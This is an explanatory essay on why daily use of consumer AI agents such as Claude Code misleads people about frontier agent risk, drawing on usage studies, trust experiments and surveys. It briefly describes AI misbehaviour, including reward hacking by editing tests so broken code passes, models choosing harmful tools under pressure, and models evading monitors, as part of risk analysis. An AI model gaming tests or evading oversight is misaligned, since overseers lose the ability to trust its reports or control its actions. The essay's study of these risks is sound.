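# Why hands-on experience with consumer AI agents misleads intuitions about frontier agent risk

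## Consumer agents, frontier agents and the inference from one to the other

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and others use them for research, paperwork and errands on the web. Someone who works with an agent every day soon forms a view of how capable it is, how much it can do alone and how far to trust it. Many people then apply that view to agents they have never used, such as those that are built on unreleased models, run for days, have wider permissions or operate by the hundreds at once.

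People who find the agents they use clumsy or helpful may infer that frontier agents are not dangerous. This is understandable, since first-hand use is often the only evidence a person has, and for many purposes it is good evidence. But it can mislead here because users experience an agent as one thing, when it consists of several parts that can change separately.

### One coding task, from prompt to finished change

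A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and a language model's output is text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window. A language model alone cannot open a file. It can produce the text of a command to open the file, but another program has to run that command.

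That other program is part of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and other agents to work with. Programmers also call the scaffold a harness. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka uses "agent" for the loop that keeps calling the model and "harness" for the software that manages what the model sees and which tools it can use.

A programmer might type "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Tests are small programs that check whether the main program does what it should. The scaffold sends the request to the model along with other material, such as standing instructions for the project and notes from earlier sessions. The model replies with a request to run the tests, and the scaffold runs them and returns the error messages. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model might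 then search for the relevant source files, read them, edit the faulty code and run the tests again. If they still fail, the loop repeats. It ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool request. The programmer then reviews the change and either keeps it or writes another prompt. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the same cycle for adding a like button, also ending with the user's own check.

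Newport's September 2026 essay *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* gives a simpler account of the loop, in which an ordinary program asks a language model what to do next, "blindly executes" the reply, updates its state and starts over. This fairly describes the simplest agent, but Claude Code puts a check between the reply and its execution. In manual mode, the scaffold asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode is a guarded form of auto-approve, the general term for settings that let an agent act without asking the user to confirm each action. The scaffold also saves a copy of each file before the model changes it, so that the user can undo the edit. A programmer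 who reports that "the AI" has never done any damage is therefore describing the combined effect of the model, the classifier, the undo function and their own supervision.

The example is also an easy one, because the work is short and can be checked quickly by running the tests. Researchers use the term "time horizon" for the length of task that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, such as half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Many tasks have no equivalent of a test suite. In a hard-to-check task, neither a program nor a quick human look can verify the result. An example is a long research report whose conclusion depends on dozens of small judgements.

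A consumer agent, such as Claude Code, is one that a company sells or releases to the public and that people use with the vendor's settings and safeguards. A frontier agent runs on a developer's most capable models, whether or not the public can get them, and often runs for long periods or in large numbers. The two categories overlap, since a company may sell an agent that runs on its best released model. The difference is clearest in internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it or without releasing it at all.

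### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Frontier agent risk is the risk of harm from a frontier agent that acts against what its developer or user intends. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act in that way. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a file name has failed through lack of ability, not misalignment. Misalignment also excludes cases where a criminal gets an agent to write malicious software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes these as misuse and points out that the system may then work exactly as its designers meant it to, with the harm coming from the person's intent. Deliberate misuse is a separate question with different evidence, and an agent's obedience to every instruction does not protect against it.

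Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for harm from the agent itself. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. They focus on loss of control, where nobody can easily regain command of a system, but the division into capability, propensity and opportunity works just as well for smaller harms.

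In the failing-tests example, a model facing a difficult bug might change the test so that the faulty code passes. This is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Capability is whether the model can work out which line of the test to change. Propensity is how likely it is to make that change in this situation, given that it can. Opportunity is whether the scaffold lets it edit the test files and whether anyone will look at them afterwards. The programmer may see the same report, "all tests pass", whether the model fixed the bug or changed the test.

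Propensity is the hardest of these to observe, because an agent that does no harm may simply have been unable to do any. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of simulated workplaces, gives a model both a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which can complete the task. The simulation then raises the pressure in steps until the model calls the harmful tool or the pressure levels run out. Since the model could have finished the work safely, a call to the harmful tool counts as evidence of propensity. Ordinary use of a consumer agent is almost never set up this way. The user sees what the agent did but rarely knows which harmful options it had.

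Opportunity depends mostly on the people who set up the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes the tendency to misbehave to the model, and argues that the agent's tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful action. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot itself send money. Bengio and colleagues add that the systems an agent touches and the permissions it holds also matter. They compare a customer service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing, which could in principle create new computing resources or copy a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that define the model). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes much the same division. It requires developers to examine propensities and affordances (roughly, what a model's setting lets it do) as well as capabilities, according to a summary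 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quantified a similar idea in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiplied the three scores because they considered risk high only when all three coincide. Monitoring evasion measures how well a model gets past a monitor, whereas opportunity also depends on whether anyone installed one.

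To test the formula, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only when the agent both reached the harmful objective and went undetected by an older model, GPT-4.1, acting as monitor. The correlation between a model's combined score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. This probably overstates the formula's accuracy a little, because the sample was only 13 models and the scenarios combined the same traits that the score measures. Across single scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57. More relevant here, knowing an agent's capability is not enough to judge how dangerous it is. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion.

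### Why the inference comes in two opposite forms

If risk behaves like the product of three factors, it is small whenever any one of them is close to zero. This makes the inference from consumer agents to frontier agents attractive, because a user who is sure that one factor is close to zero can ignore the other two.

Users draw conclusions about frontier agents from consumer agents in two ways. Some reason from their agent's incompetence. It forgets what they told it an hour ago and breaks one thing while repairing another, so they dismiss as fantasy the idea that a frontier agent could escape human control. They assume capability is near zero, and can accept any claim about the propensity to misbehave. Others reason from their agent's good behaviour. It does what they ask, admits its mistakes and has never tried anything underhand, so they conclude that worries about misalignment are overblown.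 They may accept any level of capability because they assume propensity is near zero.

People may think agents are too stupid to be dangerous, or too well behaved to be dangerous. These descriptions of agents conflict but support the same conclusion, so a person can move from one to the other without noticing. Somebody who dismissed agents as bumbling in 2025 may find the 2026 versions dependable and be no more or less concerned than before. A useful question for such a person is what an agent would have to do to count as evidence of danger.

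In both versions, the conclusion would follow if frontier agents really were incapable or really had no tendency to act against instructions. The inference can fail because a factor measured on one system may have a different value on another. Users can also misjudge the factor on their own system. For example, when a Claude Code session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. The AI then seems forgetful to the user, though much of the forgetting happens in the scaffold.

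The factors may not change independently either. Huang and colleagues compared versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised both capability and the scores for misaligned motive. Results from one family of models prove little in general, but they are enough to show that we need evidence before assuming the next model will be the same, only smarter. Small changes also compound, so if each of three factors doubles, their product is eight times as large.

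Newport makes a more careful claim that is easy to confuse with the inference from consumer agents to frontier agents. Newport writes that agents "aren't necessarily dangerous" and that millions of software developers use them every day. That is true, and daily use is good evidence that running a model in a loop with tools is not hazardous in itself. Concluding that frontier agents are safe requires a further premise, that they resemble the developers' agents in whatever matters for risk.

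Frontier agents can differ from consumer agents in four ways. The task can be longer, more difficult or harder to check than anything the user has tried. The product around the model can have different tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards. The model can be one the public has never used. And there can be many agents instead of one, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

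### The manager and the data scientist

"The AI twilight zone", a September 2026 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series, contrasts two imagined people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment with AI, worries about losing the job to it, and uses it mostly as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations. The manager finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't see what the hype is about. A data scientist at Anthropic works all day with rapidly improving AI, is "often mesmerized, even spooked" by it, and spends evenings and weekends debating with similar enthusiasts whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind.

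This sketch comes from a journalist's column that reports no survey and names neither person, though surveys do find gaps between insiders and the public. It is still useful because it shows both characters generalising from what is in front of them. The manager's case for calm is weaker than it looks, since search and email involve hardly any of the acting in a loop that makes an agent an agent. The data scientist has better evidence. Axios notes that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months ahead. But the scientist also spends every free hour among people who share the same fascination, and so gets no independent check on a frightening idea. People with access to a stronger model can see what it did in particular cases, but they cannot tell from that alone how often it would do something worse.

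People outside AI laboratories can also encounter such a gap. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled very easy questions, in videos people shared for laughs, while its paid coding agent could work coherently for an hour. Willison attributed this to the voice mode running on a much older and weaker model, which most people would not expect of the AI they can talk to. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the voice mode gave April 2024.

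## How users come to trust or dismiss an agent

The people who laughed at OpenAI's voice mode and the people who leave its coding agent to work for an hour form their opinions in much the same way. A user gives an agent a task, sees the result, infers what else the agent could do, and then uses it more, less or differently. The next task provides new evidence only about what the user chose to try. Each step can go wrong. Researchers have tested most of them, though mainly on chatbots and coding tools, and often with models that are now old.

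### What users try

Anthropic is unusually well placed to study the first step because it can examine how people use Claude Code. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four rounds of prompt and response, and each prompt sets off around ten actions. According to a classifier run on the transcripts, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

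Most users therefore stay nearby and watch an agent work in short stretches on a plan that is largely their own. They learn whether it can follow a plan, but much less about what it would do if it also had to make the plan. The data also leave out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

Users come away from a session with some hard evidence, such as passing tests, and a feeling about how it went. They have to rely on that feeling for any comparison, because they rarely see how the same task would have gone without the agent.

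### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known test of that feeling comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

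The forecasts implied that AI would cut a job that takes 100 minutes without it to 76 minutes. After the study, the programmers thought AI had cut it to 80, but the measured time was 119. With so few people, the size of the slowdown is very uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the programmers thought they had made. Outside experts also wrongly predicted large savings, with economists expecting AI to cut the time by 39% and machine learning researchers by 38%.

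The measured times came from the programmers' own records of how long each job took, yet the programmers still misjudged whether AI had helped. One likely reason is that nobody does the same job twice. Each programmer did some jobs with AI and others without, so the difference only shows up when someone adds up the times for each group and adjusts for how hard each job was.

The AI tools used in this trial are now outdated, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the slowdown might not hold in other settings or with later models. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and the new recruits about 4% less, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data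 "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

The trial's estimate calls for caution because programmers' beliefs about AI had started to affect what the trial could measure. More of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some jobs for fear of having to do them by hand. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The jobs where AI helps most were therefore missing, and the true speedup is probably larger than the estimate.

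The programmers may well have been right about those jobs, but the second trial could not test this, and neither can an ordinary user who has stopped working without AI. The first trial's finding of a gap of about 40 percentage points between felt and measured results still holds, but its finding of a slowdown does not.

Later but weaker evidence suggests that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) separately surveyed 349 technical workers early that year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can reasonably differ, since people may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was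 confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Few of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey is a poor guide to programmers in general.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found a similar pattern outside programming. Its participants were given easy and difficult versions of 12 types of task, such as writing a thank-you note, and they overestimated the benefits of AI on the easy ones.

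Some of the problems also affect people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites automatic records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The gains for individuals were real and lasting, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change all grew several times faster. A programmer who feels more productive may be right about their own work but not know what happened to the code afterwards.

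Speed is one of the easiest things to check about an agent, because anyone can time it. If experienced programmers can misjudge it after weeks of recorded work, there is little reason to expect their impressions of an agent's trustworthiness to be more accurate.

### From one answer to all the others

Nobody can try an agent on everything, so users have to generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets covering subjects from law to arithmetic.

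For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI model's answer to one did not change what people expected of its answer to the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect whether people expected correct arithmetic. In a statistical model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the responses, people had a 46% chance of revising their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the question also mattered. When an AI model got a basic question about colour right, people thought no better of its chemistry, but when it got the question wrong, they were more likely to revise their view.

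Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with what eight language models could do. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched expectations best for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, but it came last for cautious users who want to be 99% sure. That last-place ranking is weak evidence, because the differences were tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best of the eight) and the expectations came from the statistical model, not from live participants. Still, it is plausible that a better model would mislead cautious users more, because people see it give more correct answers and extend their confidence to questions it still gets wrong. People who saw Meta's Llama 2 solve a problem about consumer spending expected it to do a line of basic arithmetic, but it couldn't.

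Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise in this way because they judge an AI as they would judge a person. In the paper's model, the chance of success rises with a single hidden quantity, ability, and falls with the difficulty of the task. A success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and a failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability.

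An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent is either strong or weak, and the user thinks each is equally likely. A strong agent succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, while a weak agent succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The user sees one result and updates by Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

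| What the user sees | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New belief that it is strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure on an easy task | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Failure on a hard task | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Success on an easy task | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Success on a hard task | 80% | 20% | 80% |

One failure at an easy task is almost enough for a user to dismiss an agent. This is rational if the user knows which tasks are easy for the agent, but people know which tasks are easy for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux model the difficulty a user perceives as λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI), where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the user projects human difficulty onto the machine. At λ = 0 the user judges the AI by its own strengths and weaknesses, and at λ = 1 they judge it exactly as they would a person.

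Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether the problems people find hard are also the ones ChatGPT 3.5 gets wrong. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got each problem wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Human difficulty didn't help predict ChatGPT's mistakes, because it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

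The participants still used human difficulty as a guide to ChatGPT's performance. Among 911 people who had to predict its results, the average expectation fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. The slope was about half as steep as for people predicting another person's results, so either they projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only partly, or they assumed that a machine is good at mathematics. Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another. Success on a hard problem raised expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. Raux told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". In the laboratory, at least, the effect of difficulty was less than half as strong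 after failures as after successes, so the overreaction was mainly to hard successes.

A field experiment looked more closely at the mistakes of Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer from a set vetted by people. When it fails, it gives a sound answer to some other question. For example, one parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food would both be useless to that parent, but a person might conceivably give the first answer and would be very unlikely to give the second.

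Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real conversations like this, in which other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as a far less reasonable misunderstanding. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones, and varied only how reasonable the bad ones were. The less reasonable mistakes caused an 80% larger drop in the parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy and a 75% larger drop in trust. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group had used it, compared with 3.3% of the second, but that is only roughly 6 people and 15. Raux said on the podcast Colloquy that about 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful, so the parents who left were mostly rejecting a good source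 because its rare errors seemed unreasonable.

An experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests that people still expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't.

The AI models in these experiments are long out of date, and their scores don't show what a current agent gets wrong, but the findings are about how people judge AI. Those findings could still go out of date, since users who have spent years with AI may have learned to project less. Vafa and colleagues call for repeating their survey over time for that reason. The experiments also dealt with single answers, whereas an agent's user sees a long chain of actions. They tested only whether people expected an AI to get things right, so they leave open whether users go on to infer good intentions from good work, which matters a great deal for the well-behaved version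 of the inference.

### How the next use changes

People show how much they trust an agent by what they let it do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed every turn in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat as the number of users doubled.

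The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released better models, so model improvements probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved.

The same study tracked how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic takes this to mean that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls a form of active monitoring.

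That is a reasonable reading, but the data allow others. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that Claude Code's settings at the time made new users approve everything by default. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test, so people may not learn to supervise in the same way in law or medicine. The reasons for interrupting are fairly mundane. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some interruptions may simply reflect impatience. People who gave up on Claude Code never reached their 750th session, so some of the apparent growth in trust may only mean that the more trusting users stayed.

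People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. With other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats both figures as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Data from later in 2026 cast doubt on whether users who approved each action were ever supervising the agent closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and says that manual review "can become habitual". Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. But Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. According to a summary on the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They caught about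 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users seem to review plans more carefully than commands, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed.

Each approval that turns out fine makes the next one easier to give. After thousands of approvals and no disasters, a user will feel that they have been checking the agent's work and that it keeps passing, but for most of that time they may not have been looking closely enough to notice a failure. Auto mode is now the default, so new users can hand over this much control before they have built up trust. This makes auto-approval a poorer sign of what users believe about the agent, and new users will have less practice reviewing individual actions.

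### How the same process produces trust and dismissal

Suppose two people start using the same agent. One has heard extravagant claims about it and tests them with increasingly tricky questions from their own field. The agent soon makes a mistake that no competent colleague would make, so this person decides the claims were advertising and stops using it. The other has a job to finish and puts up with the early failures. They learn which requests work, how to word them, and how to spot the typical errors, and they find the agent useful enough to forgive its remaining faults.

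Both people have taken the evidence into account, and they may be equally clever. But from then on, the first person gets no more evidence, while the second gets plenty, increasingly from tasks they picked because the agent does them well, as METR's programmers did with their 20-hour jobs. The two people's opinions should move further apart over time, even if the agent never changes.

Usage data fit parts of this account. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, apparent novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Across all sessions, novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, so easier tasks are unlikely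 to explain the whole difference. But the ratings come from the transcripts, so some users may have looked like novices because their sessions were going badly. The data also don't track users' opinions, so they cannot show that people divide into those who trust agents and those who dismiss them.

Dreyfuss and Raux derive a similar split mathematically. In their model, a firm has an easy task and a hard one, and can give each to a human or an AI. The firm knows how good people are, learns about the AI only by using it, and assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for the AI as they are for people (complete projection, λ = 1). Such a firm can never settle on using the AI for only one task. If the AI beats people at that task, the firm concludes that the AI has higher ability and must be better at the other task too. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether. Not using the AI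 at all is always stable, however good the AI is, because a firm that has stopped using it gets no evidence that could change its mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested this on people, using easy problems that humans got right 78% of the time and hard ones they got right 23% of the time. The AI got 66% of each right. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or the AI, saw the result each time, and then made a final choice for each type. The right choice was the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI was called Morgan and chatted like a commercial chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for both types. When the same AI was presented as a black box, 15% did, and more people split the work correctly (73% against 55%). Each group had fewer than 60 people. An earlier, larger round also found that fewer people overused the AI when it was a black box, but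 no more of them chose correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux attributed this to participants misjudging which problems people find hard.

Consumer agents have names and write in the first person, which encourages the all-or-nothing judgement if this result carries over to them. The judgement can also flip as an AI improves. In an extension of their model, Dreyfuss and Raux find that people who project human difficulty onto an improving AI start using it later than they should, then give it every task, including those that people still do better.

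## What surveys show about use, expertise and worry

Usage logs record what people let an agent do, but not what they think about AI in general, which surveys can measure. In several surveys, people who use AI heavily worry less about it than people who don't. This doesn't necessarily mean that heavy users understand the technology best, or that other people would worry less after trying it.

That would follow only if using AI made people calmer, and calmer about frontier agents in particular. Most surveys ask about other things, especially jobs.

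### Heavy users are calmer

The largest of these surveys is the Public Record, for which the pollster YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms from AI and asked them to pick those that concerned them personally, then rate how worried they were. The survey counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried, which is a low threshold.

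Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all. The gap for cognitive dependency was also 16 points, at 46% compared with 62%.

About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. These users were less worried than the general public about every harm the survey listed, including AI "going rogue". Anthropic says the difference "probably reflects differences in the outlook of early adopters", and doesn't credit it to their experience with AI. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users said they try new technology before most people or adopt it early, compared with 30% of the public. They were also more likely to be young, male, urban,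 employed and college-educated.

These users differ from other people in many ways besides how much they use AI, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. The survey included 2,717 of them, enough to keep the sampling error to around two percentage points.

Anthropic suggests that experience may partly explain the gap in worry about job loss. People who use AI may learn to work with it in ways that make them harder to replace, or they may discover its limitations. The second possibility is a small-scale version of inferring from an agent's incompetence that the risk is low. A worker who sees AI do part of their job badly has good reason to feel safe this year, but less reason to feel safe about later models.

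### Why the calm may not come from use

Users may be calmer for at least three reasons. Using AI may reduce worry, which is the exposure explanation. Worry may reduce use, since people who fear or dislike AI have a reason to avoid it. Or a third factor, such as a general enthusiasm for technology, may make people both calmer and more likely to use AI. The last two are forms of selection, because people with different beliefs sort themselves into users and non-users. All three would produce the same correlation in a survey where each person is interviewed only once.

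A rough calculation shows how much selection could contribute. Suppose using AI has no effect on worry, and early adopters are 20 percentage points less worried than everyone else. The 20 points are invented, but the Public Record puts the share of early adopters at roughly 65% among the heaviest users and 30% among the public. The heaviest users would then be (0.65 − 0.30) × 20, or 7 points, less worried than the public. For a 16-point difference, early adopters would have to be about 46 points less worried than everyone else, so early adoption alone probably could not explain a gap that large. Differences in age, sex, employment and other characteristics could also contribute.

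Some differences would work in the opposite direction. In the same survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. The heaviest users tend to be better educated, which by itself should make them more worried about their jobs, so adjusting for education might widen the gap. Selection is a serious problem for the exposure explanation, but it doesn't prove that exposure has no effect.

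Some users also quit, which can change the averages for those who remain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations with it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this might be because early adopters are different, or because people who got poor results may already have left. Average worry could likewise fall just because alarmed users quit, and the growth of trust in Claude Code could have a similar explanation.

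Other evidence suggests that people who are more familiar with AI don't always worry less about it. Anthropic interviewed about 81,000 Claude users in December 2025 and found that worry about job loss was concentrated in occupations where Claude already does the most work. Anthropic measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude. For each 10-point increase in exposure, the share of users who saw a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 points. That increase is small, but people in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

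Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey in April 2026. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions, so the data on their use didn't depend on self-reports. The people who delegated most to Claude expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work.

These two findings are compatible because they measure different kinds of closeness to AI. A programmer may see that AI can do much of a programmer's job and also feel well ahead of colleagues who use it less. The second survey has its own selection problem. Everyone in it used Claude, Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, and around 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American employment. The survey can be used to compare heavy users with lighter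 ones, but it reveals little about people who tried Claude and gave up.

Calm can also be a poor guide to a person's own exposure to harm. The Public Record asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't. People may expect disruption simply because they have a lot of work to do, not because they have lost the ability to think. Still, the group that relied on AI more worried less, possibly because heavy reliance feels normal to the person doing it.

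Worry has not disappeared as AI use has spread. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, reported that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same May 2026 poll, 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% agreed that it would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. Hands-on experience also appears to give some people new worries. Most people reacted positively to their own use, but 39% of users thought they were becoming overly dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

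Longer trends don't show that using AI simply makes people less worried, either. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while use was growing quickly. But national trends can't isolate the effect of use. News coverage may also affect concern, and concern might have risen even further if use hadn't grown.

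To separate exposure from selection, researchers would have to give a random group of people access to an agent and later compare their beliefs with those of people without access. Following the same people from before they start using agents would also help, though less. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the parenting chatbot randomly varied the mistakes parents saw and showed that experience can change trust. But it measured trust in a chatbot's answers, and fears about frontier agents may not respond in the same way.

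### What Anthropic's staff expect

People who work at an AI company provide a more extreme comparison. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. They chose the staff, who build and use frontier AI every day, to learn how the people closest to the technology see the future.

Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, describes how the two samples differed. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 through an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the adult population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments that month and did not weight their answers. Half the public respondents answered about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the employees answered about 2030.

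Both groups said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was about technical ability, not whether employers would use AI for the task. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed widely about what it would be able to do by 2030.

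| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

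The first gap is probably a little wider than it looks, because the analysis left out members of the public who answered "don't know", between 12% and 21% depending on the question. Counting them would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

Even so, the public does not seem dismissive. Survey respondents rated present AI about as highly as Anthropic's staff did, unlike Axios' imagined manager, who looks at today's AI and doesn't understand the hype. A large minority also expected AI to reach the top of science within four years. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 people in September, the 39% had risen to 44%. Personal experience probably doesn't explain such a quick rise, since most people's use of AI would not have changed much in a month.

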